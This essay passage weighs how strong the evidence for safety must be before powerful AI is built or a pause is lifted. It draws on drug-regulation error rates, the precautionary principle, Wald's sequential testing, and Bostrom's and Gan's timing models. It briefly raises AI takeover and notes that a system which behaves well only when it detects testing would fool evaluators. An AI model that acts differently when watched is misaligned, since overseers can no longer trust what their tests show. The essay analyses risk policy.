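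The example assumes that AI would have saved all 680 million. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. The illustrative figures given earlier for a year's delay were 19 million and 3 million deaths, so a ten-year pause would lead to 190 million or 30 million. A pause that removed one point of risk would therefore save lives on balance only under the lower figure. The case for it would be stronger if it removed more than one point. One of Barnett's critics granted that a pause would be a mistake if it lowered the risk by less than about one point a year and future people didn't count, but expected it to lower the risk by considerably more.

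Other critics of the argument about AI civilizations said that Barnett had given no evidence that such a civilization would be as valuable as a human one, and that future humans are much more likely than AIs to share our values. One argued that if we don't know what AIs would care about, we should find out before letting them replace us. Barnett answered that, given the same uncertainty, AIs might turn out to have better values than ours, in which case a delay meant to keep humans in charge would make the future worse.

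Barnett's argument needs more than uncertainty about how good an AI civilization would be. Suppose it is equally likely to be as good as a human one or worth nothing. A takeover then loses half the value of the future on average, and reducing the risk of one by a percentage point is worth five million years of delay instead of ten million, which still favors delay. The case for delay disappears only if the chance that AIs would do much better than humans makes up for the chance that they would do much worse. Barnett thinks we have no reason to favor either possibility. His critics think we do, because we know something about what humans value and almost nothing about what an AI that had seized power would value.

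### How drug regulators could set the bar

Both mistakes are easier to measure in medicine. A regulator can approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. In a standard trial, statisticians set the chance of the first mistake at 2.5 percent, so about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs tested would pass. They use the same figure for mild and fatal diseases.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what the rate would be if the regulator tried to minimize the total expected harm from both errors. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), explains the method in full. They assumed that a new drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. They used American data on harm from medical treatment to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 1 is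 death. They set the harm of rejecting a drug that works equal to the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and disability among the people who had it.

They also counted harm from the trial itself. A larger trial exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless, and if the drug works, everyone else has to wait longer for it. They then looked for the trial size and passing mark that gave the lowest expected harm.

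The table gives results for five of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied. The last column applies the threshold formula to their costs.

| Disease | Cost per patient of rejecting a drug that works | Best rate of approving useless drugs | How likely the drug must be to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 21% |
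| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 percent is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

Pancreatic cancer has the highest stakes in the table and the lowest bar for approval, because a patient who will soon die without treatment has little to lose from a drug that may not work. The bar for rejecting a drug rises by as much as the bar for approval falls, so the regulator should reject one only if it is more than 91 percent likely to be useless. Cases like this support the objectors most, since doing nothing is so dangerous that caution requires stronger evidence than acting does. But even here, the high stakes lower the bar for acting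 instead of raising both bars.

The numbers are open to dispute. A drug's earlier trial results might justify odds better or worse than even, and using the same 0.07 for every useless drug is crude. But a regulator who disagrees with a number can change it and see how that affects the result.

Regulators have begun to allow this kind of reasoning. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) would let a company propose a standard of success that weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of not approving an effective one. For conventional trials, the usual limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes is still 2.5 percent.

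A developer of powerful AI has no such table. Medical records show how many people pancreatic cancer kills and how often treatments injure patients. For AI, people disagree about how bad each error would be, and misjudging either one changes the threshold.

### A margin for miscalculation

One way to allow for such mistakes is to demand more than a narrow advantage. In 2024 a former member of OpenAI's safety teams proposed that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, if the people deciding were confident that their estimate was not off by a factor of ten.

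In the formula, a tenfold margin multiplies *L* by ten:

*p > 10L / (10L + B)*

If the expected gains from building must be ten times the expected losses, the probability of success needed to justify building rises from 50 percent to 91 percent when the stakes are equal. In Bostrom's model, the same margin lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 77 percent if success brings 1,400 years of life, and from 33 percent to about 5 percent if it brings 60 years. The margin reduces the acceptable risk by a larger proportion when the benefits are modest.

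Another researcher objected that a tenfold margin would cripple honest and responsible developers, though he granted that such a policy might still be good. The proposer then dropped the tenfold figure and suggested something closer to 95 percent confidence, after adjusting for one's own bias, that the action would do more good than harm.

An objector will ask why people who want to hold back should not need the same margin. Those people can also miscalculate, by underestimating how many people AI would save or overestimating how much a halt would reduce the danger. If errors are equally likely in both directions, requiring a margin only for building favors restraint, and that preference needs a justification.

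Bias could justify requiring a tenfold margin before building. A company that expects to earn billions from a system, and whose staff have spent years on it, will probably overrate its safety, as Clifford's shipowner did with his ship. If the company's estimates tend to be ten times too favorable, a tenfold margin only corrects them. Advocates of restraint have biases too, and if an outsider found that they exaggerated danger by a similar amount, the outsider should also correct for that. The two corrections would then cancel, leaving the threshold where it started.

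A forced choice cannot accommodate a full margin on each side. With equal stakes, building would then require a probability of safety above 91 percent, and holding back would require one below 9 percent. The panel's 80 percent falls between those thresholds, as would most estimates worth arguing about, so neither choice would meet its requirement.

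## Does demanding strong evidence both ways leave no permitted choice?

Lawyers and philosophers had already met this difficulty, of requirements that no available choice can satisfy, in environmental regulation.

### Rules that forbid everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined the idea that governments should guard against possible harms before scientists have established them. He accepted weak versions, which say only that a lack of decisive evidence doesn't justify doing nothing. For example, people buy smoke alarms without proof that a fire is coming. He objected to the strong version, under which a government must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

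Sunstein objected that such a rule gives no direction, which differs from the usual complaint that it would be ruinously expensive. Regulation creates risks too, and the rule forbids those as well. For example, US officials in 2001 were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as five. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water companies and drive their customers to private wells containing even more arsenic. If the government had to avoid every plausible risk, it could not tighten the limit, but it could not keep the existing one either.

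The same problem arises with long drug trials, which keep out bad medicines but delay good ones. Sunstein asked whether the precaution was to require the trials or not to require them.

He thought people overlook the problem because they consider one danger at a time, and because losing something they have bothers them more than missing out on a benefit they never had. The objectors make a similar charge against people who want to halt AI. A rule against any step that might lead to catastrophe forbids building powerful AI, but it also forbids going without it, since AI might have stopped a pandemic that kills everyone.

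In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that most replies to this problem fail. Some defenders of the principle set a minimum standard of evidence, so that far-fetched dangers don't count. Steel answers that the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard. Others say that a precaution is always against one particular danger, so a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a serious side effect when deciding what to do.

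Steel's own solution is to make the principle adjustable. Each version specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. He then requires *consistency*, which means a version can justify a precaution only if that same version does not also recommend against it. If several precautions pass, he prefers the cheapest.

Ord's estimates show how this might work for AI. A version that forbids any course with at least a 1 percent chance of causing or allowing an existential catastrophe would rule out building powerful AI now, because he puts the risk from AI with the wrong aims at 1 in 10. It would allow a two-year pause, because the other risks on his list total only about 1 in 700 over two years. It might forbid a permanent ban, because those other risks total about 7 percent over a century. If powerful AI would have removed more than a seventh of them,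 never building it would leave more than one percentage point of avoidable risk.

Steel's requirement removes the contradiction, but someone still has to choose which version of the rule to use. If the harm that counts is a million deaths, the rule forbids both building and a one-year pause, on either of the illustrative figures for delayed medicine, and we have to look for another version. To choose one, we have to judge how bad each mistake would be, and the same judgment sets the threshold in a forced choice.

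### Believing and acting

Some of the paralysis comes from treating two decisions as one. A developer has to decide what to believe about a system and what to do with it, and these decisions need not require equally strong evidence.

Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, describe a traveler at a Boston station who hears from a stranger that the train stops in Foxboro. The stranger's word is enough for the traveler to know this if it hardly matters where the train stops, but if the traveler's career depends on reaching Foxboro, it is not enough and the traveler should check. They argue that someone who knows that the train stops in Foxboro, and knows that boarding is best if it does, can work out that boarding is best, and should board. A traveler who ought to check first therefore doesn't know that the train stops there.

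Mark Schroeder (2008) argued in *Stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’* that high stakes have this effect only in some situations. In one of his examples, Hannah and Sarah must deposit their paychecks by noon on a Saturday to pay a bill. Only one of their bank's two branches is open, and they have time to try just one. Hannah remembers that the branch on Chapala Street was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Schroeder thought she could know which branch to try, however large the bill, because having no opinion would be as bad for her as having a wrong one.

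In another example, they are NASA engineers choosing between two alloys for a space shuttle. Early research favors the first alloy. A mistake in either direction could kill astronauts, but the engineers can wait for more research. Here Schroeder thought the high stakes did matter, and that the engineers should not yet believe either answer. In his model, believing a claim is better than having no opinion only if

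*evidence for the claim + cost of having no opinion ≥ cost of believing the claim falsely*

If wrongly believing that the system is safe and wrongly believing that it is unsafe would both be disastrous, and having no opinion would do little harm, then both beliefs need strong evidence. The evidence required for each belief can therefore increase at the same time, unlike the two thresholds in a forced choice.

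Schroeder later changed his mind about Hannah. In *The Epistemic Consequences of Forced Choice* (2017), he replied to a critic, Andy Mueller, who thought Hannah did not know which branch was open. Schroeder now doubted that the disadvantage of having no opinion could be a reason to believe anything, because "forced action does not require belief". Hannah can drive to Chapala Street because that branch is more likely to be open, without believing it is open.

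The same is true of the panel assessing an AI system. Its members may lack the evidence to believe either that the system is safe or that it is unsafe. They still think it is 80 percent likely to be safe, and if they have to choose, they can compare that figure with the threshold and act, so requiring strong evidence for either belief doesn't rule out both actions.

Price's principle is also about belief, or at least about what to take seriously. He used it to criticize the journal *Nature* for dismissing worries about existential risk from AI. In that case, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for dismissing a risk than for taking it seriously, because taking it seriously for a while requires only some attention and money. Not building powerful AI could mean giving up much more, so the standards of evidence for building it and for not building it may differ less.

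Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect knowledge. Those who think they do usually say that falling short of certainty can affect what we should do, and that higher stakes make it harder to know things. Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, argue that these two ideas fit together badly. One reason may be that the threshold in a forced choice doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so a claim that was probable enough to act on remains so when both mistakes become worse by the same factor. A developer doesn't need to settle this debate, since the decision depends on the probabilities and on how bad each mistake would be, whichever side is right.

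### Two limits instead of one threshold

The traveler and the engineers could find out more before deciding, an option that a forced choice leaves out. During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, analysts in a US government research group at Columbia University, were working on how to judge between two hypotheses. The mathematician Abraham Wald solved their problem by letting the tester decide after each result whether to continue testing.

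Wald's method amounts to setting two limits on the probability that the system is safe. After each test, the tester accepts that the system is safe and proceeds if the probability has reached the upper limit, accepts that it is unsafe and holds back if the probability has fallen to the lower one, and runs another test if it lies between them. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other method with equally low error rates needs fewer tests on average.

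The best limits depend on the penalties for mistakes and for testing. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* uses a penalty of 25 for either mistake and 1.25 for each test, which puts the best limits at about 26 and 79 percent. If the penalty for each test doubles, the tester stops sooner and is wrong more often.

Heesen (2013), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, gives a formula for the simple case where the two mistakes are equally bad and every test is equally reliable. The table applies it to tests that give the right answer 80 percent of the time. The tester starts with even odds that the system is safe. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by four and each failure divides them by four, so the tester only has to track the number of passes minus the number of failures.

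| Cost of a mistake, if one test costs 1 | Lead needed to stop | Proceed if at least this likely to be safe | Hold back if at least this likely to be unsafe | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 30 | 2 | 94% | 94% | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 8 |

In this case, the standards of evidence for approving and rejecting a system rise together, as the objectors argue they should in their third step. This is possible because a tester who meets neither standard may keep testing. If a mistake is as bad as having to run 100 tests, a panel that is 80 percent confident in the system should keep testing. It should approve the system once the further tests have produced two more passes than failures, or reject it once they have produced four more failures than passes.

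Less reliable tests can lower the confidence needed to decide either way. Suppose the tests are right only 60 percent of the time and a mistake is still 100 times as bad as running one test. By Heesen's formula, the tester should then stop at about 84 percent confidence in either direction, which would take about 13 tests on average. Continuing to 98.5 percent would not be worth it. If the tests were no better than coin flips, the tester should decide at once. So anyone who thinks that today's safety tests reveal very little has a reason to want better tests, but a poor reason to wait for more of the same ones.

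The formula also requires the tests to be independent. Ten tests that all miss the same problems may provide hardly more evidence than one, and a developer who counted them as ten independent tests would be much too confident.

### When both bars stay where they are

Higher stakes move the limits apart only if mistakes become more costly *relative to testing*. The MIT lecture notes *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003) explain why. (SPRT stands for sequential probability ratio test, the usual name for Wald's method.) If the costs of both mistakes and of each test are all multiplied by ten, every testing plan becomes ten times as costly, so the cheapest plan stays the same. In the table, a mistake that costs 1,000 requires 99.9 percent confidence when each test costs 1. If each test costs 10, the required confidence falls back to 98.5 percent.

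The main drawback of testing powerful AI further may well be the delay, and delay often does more harm when the benefits are larger. In Bostrom's basic model, about one person in 40 dies each year before superintelligence arrives, so a year's delay loses about one-fortieth of what a successful launch would bring, however many years of life that is. If an objector promises longer lives, the loss from wrongly holding back and the loss from a year of checking grow by the same proportion.

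The proportions are very different for people who count future generations. If either mistake would lose humanity most of a billion-year future, a one-year test loses about a billionth as much. Both limits are therefore close to certainty, as long as the tests are informative. This makes the claim that high stakes raise the evidence needed for either choice much stronger on an impersonal view than on a person-affecting one.

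### How much is a test worth?

The *value of information* is how much better one expects to decide after a test than before it. Suppose that *B* and *L* are both 100 and that the system is 80 percent likely to be safe. Building it now has an expected value of

*0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60*

and never building it is worth zero. Now suppose that a perfect test is available. The developer would build the system if it passed and drop it if it failed, which gives an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of gaining nothing. That is worth 80, so the test is worth 20.

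The developer should wait for the test as long as the expected loss from the delay is less than 20. That means waiting up to ten years if the loss is 2 a year, or up to two years if it is 10 a year. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Probability that the system is safe | Value of building now | Value with a perfect test | Value of the test | Longest wait if delay costs 2 a year | Longest wait if delay costs 10 a year |
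|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98 | 99 | 1 | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 20 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 20% | −60 | 20 | 20 | 10 years | 2 years |

A perfect test is worth the smaller of *pB*, the expected benefit lost by not building, and *(1 − p)L*, the expected loss from building, because the developer would expect to lose that much by making the better choice without the test. The test is worth most when the two choices are closest in expected value. If *B* and *L* are equal, it is worth as much to a developer who would otherwise give up a system that is 20 percent likely to be safe as to one who would otherwise build a system that is 80 percent likely to be safe.

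If *B* and *L* rise to 1,000 and delay still costs 2 a year, a developer at 80 percent should be willing to wait up to 100 years. If the cost of delay also rises tenfold, to 20 a year, the longest wait is 10 years again.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, and this can sharply reduce their value. At 80 percent confidence, a test that is right 90 percent of the time is worth 10, so the longest waits it justifies are half as long as for a perfect test. A single test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing, because a failure would only lower the developer's confidence to 50 percent, where building is still as good as not building. Several such tests could be worth having, because two failures would change the decision.

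These waits are only illustrations. They depend on the assumed costs and leave out any progress researchers might make on safety in the meantime.

### Waiting is also holding back

Nobody has the system while the tests go on, so waiting for a test gives people who want restraint what they want for that period and leaves others without the benefits, even though it looks like a compromise between building and not building. As James said, leaving the question open is itself a decision, so someone who asks for more testing needs a reason to think the results will be worth the delay.

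It is usually easier to show that a developer should wait than that the system should never be built. In the worked example, never building a safe system loses 100, while waiting a year for a test loses 2 or 10, so a developer can have good reason to wait even on quite weak evidence that the system is unsafe. The case for waiting is weaker if a temporary halt is likely to become permanent, as wolajacy fears, or if the halt itself does damage. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

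Steel wants governments to act on uncertain dangers, but also warns against using scientific uncertainty as a reason for continual delay. Wald's method gives some protection against this, because the tester can work out both limits before starting and has to stop on reaching either one. If the tests are informative, the tester will reach a limit sooner or later. A pause without any tests or research does the same harm through delay and leaves the panel at 80 percent.

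Anyone who proposes a pause can therefore fairly be asked which tests would take place during it and which results would be good enough to go ahead. The 2025 statement on superintelligence requires a scientific consensus but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough for one.

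## How long is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A delay gives testers time to find out how dangerous a system is and researchers time to make it less dangerous. Meanwhile, people keep dying of other causes, and other disasters may happen. A developer who can choose when to launch has to judge when the benefit of another year of safety work no longer outweighs the harm of waiting.

### The simplest timing rule

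Bostrom credits a minimal model of this choice to Binder (2021). Suppose that launching a system today would carry a probability *x* of catastrophe, and that safety research lowers *x* by a fraction *r* each year. Let *d* be the background hazard. If we wait another year, the risk from AI falls by about *rx*. But there is a probability *d* that some other disaster comes first, and then we lose the chance of success we already had, which was 1 − *x*. Waiting improves our chances as long as

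*rx > d(1 − x)*

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*x = d / (r + d)*

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all at about 50 percent. We can use his figure as the starting risk, though it isn't a forecast for a launch tomorrow. Suppose also that research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. The table applies the rule to two background hazards.

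| | Background hazard 0.1% a year | Background hazard 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch when the AI risk has fallen to | 1% | 20% |
| Length of the wait | 39 years | 9 years |
| Chance of success if we launch now | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success if we launch at the best time | 95% | 64% |

The lower hazard is close to Ord's estimates for existential catastrophes other than AI, which total about 0.07 percent a year. The higher is the yearly chance of death that Bostrom assumes for an average person. So in this example, someone who cares about the survival of humanity should wait 39 years, and someone who cares only about people alive today should wait 9. A 39-year delay would give people alive today only a 37 percent chance of seeing a successful launch, which is worse than launching at once.

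The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach an acceptable level of risk, but not what that level is. If the risk started at 25 percent instead of 50, both waits would be about seven years shorter.

The speed of safety research matters more. If it cut the risk by 50 percent a year, someone thinking of humanity's survival should wait 11 years and launch with a 0.2 percent risk, while someone thinking of people alive today should wait a little under 5 years and launch with a 5 percent risk. If it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, the first person should wait 170 years, and the second should launch immediately, with a 50 percent risk.

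If safety research makes no progress, following the rule means launching at any risk short of certain disaster, because the rule counts only the chance of an eventual successful launch. It treats never launching as a total loss, since some other disaster would eventually wipe us out. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that disaster is 1,000 years away on average, and most people would think 1,000 more years of human history were worth something. The rule is a reasonable guide only when research is making progress.

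### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom's basic timing model gives some value to the years before launch and allows for deaths after it, but for most starting risks its results are close to those of the simple rule. The table shows some of the waiting times that Bostrom calculates to be best.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
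| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate rate. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while the danger barely falls.

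Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the recommended wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years when he discounts the future at 3 percent a year, falls to 6.7 when life after launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 when people are also averse to risk. These waits are fairly close together, but the recommendation is unstable when safety research is slow. With a yearly cut of only 1 percent, the same steps change it from launching now to waiting 29 years, then back to launching now, and then to waiting 4.4 years.

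It also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year because that gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But the 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75 percent of the 8.2 billion alive, since most people are far from old age. At that rate, the simple rule gives a wait of 20 years in the 50 percent example, with a launch at a risk of 7 percent. The right answer for people alive today is between 9 and 20 years, because their death rate will rise as they get older. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait becomes several years instead of eight months.

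### A short pause at the end

Safety progress has so far been made at a constant rate, but Bostrom thinks it will speed up sharply once developers have a system capable enough to launch. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on a stronger one. Afterward they can examine the system itself, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then several years at roughly the old pace, and very little after that.

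Under these assumptions, the best pause once the system exists often lasts months or a few years. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, a capable system would normally arrive after five years, but the best plan for some levels of risk is to launch after 1.3 years.

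That plan works only if the developer recognizes when to pause. People who favor a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, sometimes called a surgical pause, admit that we might not know when we are on the verge of it. Bostrom also assumes the jump in safety progress and has not measured it. If the jump is smaller than he expects, a developer who sped up to reach it will have given up years of ordinary research for very little.

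In Bostrom's most elaborate model, the developer also tests the system. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1 percent to 99 percent and averaging 50 percent. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test. The system's chance of failing equals its current chance of causing catastrophe.

One pass would lower the developer's estimate from 50 percent to about 20 by Bayes' rule, ignoring the safety work between tests, and one failure would raise it to about 80. A second pass would lower it only to about 12. The tests quickly expose a terrible system, but they are much worse at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, where the decision is often hardest.

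As in Wald's method, the best plan has no fixed launch date, and the developer decides after each test whether to keep waiting. In this model, the expected delay is usually no more than a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. A demand for strong evidence is closer to this plan than to a fixed moratorium, because the length of the delay depends on the test results.

The tests in the model, however, are better than we should expect real tests to be, because they directly sample the danger of a real launch. A system that behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested would pass far more often than its true risk warranted, and the developer would launch too soon. Bostrom adds that testing is of little use unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans because of it.

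### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, drops the simplifying assumption of a single launch. Jones assumes that AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year people use it, and asks how long they should keep using it. Even a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about a third over 40 years. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If that value falls quickly, people soon gain little from more growth while still risking the comfortable lives they have. Jones also finds that people should accept a much larger total risk if AI lowers death rates, because they would then gain years of life as well as income.

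*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines the danger of operating a powerful model with the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and doesn't by itself reduce the second, because the company still makes the same advances. Slower development is safer only if researchers use the time to learn something that protects against later models.

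Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay no stage of development by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. He takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. He assumes that, at full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI along the way.

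Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

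Gan's own plan is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development schedule. Because the company's computing power quadruples every year, starting a year late would let it match the original pace of research with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the remainder for safety. At the lowest productivity for which the plan fulfills both promises, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose all the services they would have had in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

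These figures rest on forecasters' judgments. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. That rate of reduction is also the *r* in the simple rule. People who learn that *r* is low can draw opposite conclusions. If someone counts only people alive today, the starting risk is 50 percent, and research removes just 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, then under the simple rule they should launch now. A fixed limit of 1 percent on the total risk would instead require a wait of about 390 years. A regulator who sets such a limit has decided beforehand that no loss from delay could justify exceeding it, and the objectors can reasonably ask for evidence for that judgment.

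Gan also gives a reason to doubt that the whole delay should come at the end. Researchers may learn more from later models, but a late pause doesn't reduce the risks a company has already taken to build them.

### Who agreed to these odds?

In Bostrom's basic model, if there is no safety progress, it is best to launch at once even at a 95 percent risk of extinction. Haggstrom thinks a result like this should make us distrust the whole approach. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think anyone who proposed it was out of their mind.

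Bostrom's partial answer is that what people say they want can differ from what is good for them, because they misjudge the facts or give the answer that sounds respectable. Haggstrom calls it paternalism to override people's stated wishes on those grounds. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose the kind that risks killing everyone in order to give them longer lives.

Haggstrom also suspects Bostrom can disown any alarming conclusion by saying he was only working out what follows if future people don't count. He wants Bostrom to take responsibility for publishing that half of the analysis first. In a note at the top of the online version, Bostrom says he planned to include the other half but left it out because the paper was already long, and that it may never get done. He also asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. The note is candid, but for someone who cares about future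 generations, the missing half could turn a 9-year wait into a 39-year one.

Even among people alive today, interests conflict sharply in ways that an average hides. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, then under the simple rule someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch at 50 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying each year is about 0.07 percent, should wait until the risk is below 1 percent, at least while still young. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay.

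Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in the online material for their book, that as far as they know nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* they recommend brain preservation to anyone who cannot wait, arguing that it offers better odds than a superintelligence that nobody controls. Nobody has yet revived a preserved brain, so both bets are very speculative. Their point about consent is stronger, because Bostrom's heart patient risks only his own life by choosing surgery, while a dying person who supports an early launch also risks the life of the 20-year-old.

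### Can a delay be undone?

Unlike extinction, a delay does not seem to be permanent. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why this difference matters in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about developing natural areas that nobody could restore afterward.

Suppose a dam would be worth 20, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30. On average the valley is worth 15, so a government that has to choose today should build the dam. If it can wait until it knows what the valley is worth, it will build the dam and gain 20 if the valley is worth 0, or keep the valley if it is worth 30, for an average of 25. Waiting is therefore better than building today as long as the delay costs less than 5. The government gets this advantage only by leaving the valley alone while it waits, because flooding it can't be undone.

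A developer who waits can still launch later, but launching a system that kills everyone can't be undone. Anthropic made a similar point in June 2026, when it said that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this statement skeptically and remarks that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars already coming in.

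The argument fails if a pause is likely to become permanent, because waiting would then close off an option too. Matthew Barnett thinks there is a considerable chance of this. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* he points to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit, and says it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. wolajacy fears that a pause would drive investors away, and says that only the long-run improvement in computer chips (Moore's law) would then push AI forward. But chips would still improve, so this argument implies only that AI would arrive much later.

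Bostrom describes how a pause could last forever without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they will always prefer to wait a few more decades. When those decades have passed, their successors will have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing. This is a problem for advocates of a global pause, because the stronger the body that enforces it, the more easily that body could prolong it. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, worries that a world government powerful enough to enforce a moratorium could also bring permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

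Katja Grace finds the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. She also objects to taking huge risks now merely because we don't trust later generations to decide for themselves.

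Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 1 percent chance that development stops forever, and that stopping forever is as bad as extinction. The background hazard then rises from 0.1 percent a year to 1.1 percent. Under the simple rule, in the example where the risk begins at 50 percent, the best level of risk at which to launch rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. The best wait falls sharply, from 39 years to 16, but is still long.

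Both assumptions are doubtful. A 1 percent chance each year means that a 39-year pause would have about a one-in-three chance of never ending. That rate may be too high or too low for a world in which many companies and governments want the technology. A permanent halt may also be less bad than extinction, since people would still be alive. If it were half as bad, the best level of risk at which to launch would be about 5 percent, and if it were a tenth as bad, about 2 percent. The fear of a permanent halt is most compelling for someone who counts only people alive today and expects AI to give them 1,400 years, and much less so for someone who thinks humanity could flourish for a very long time without powerful AI.

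The risk that a short pause becomes permanent is also small compared with what the pause might achieve. On the same assumptions, a two-year pause would have a 2 percent chance of becoming permanent and would lower the risk from AI by about nine percentage points.

Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Humanity can still launch the system next year, but people who die before then won't benefit, and for someone with a year to live, a long pause is the same as a permanent one. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting preserves options, but only for those who survive the wait. When we count only people alive today, each death removes a small part of what waiting was supposed to preserve. The rule already accounts for these deaths in *d*.

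### What would extra time buy now?

The argument so far depends on researchers using the time well. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause. The models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and using them to study the dangers of powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says the models of 2026 are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

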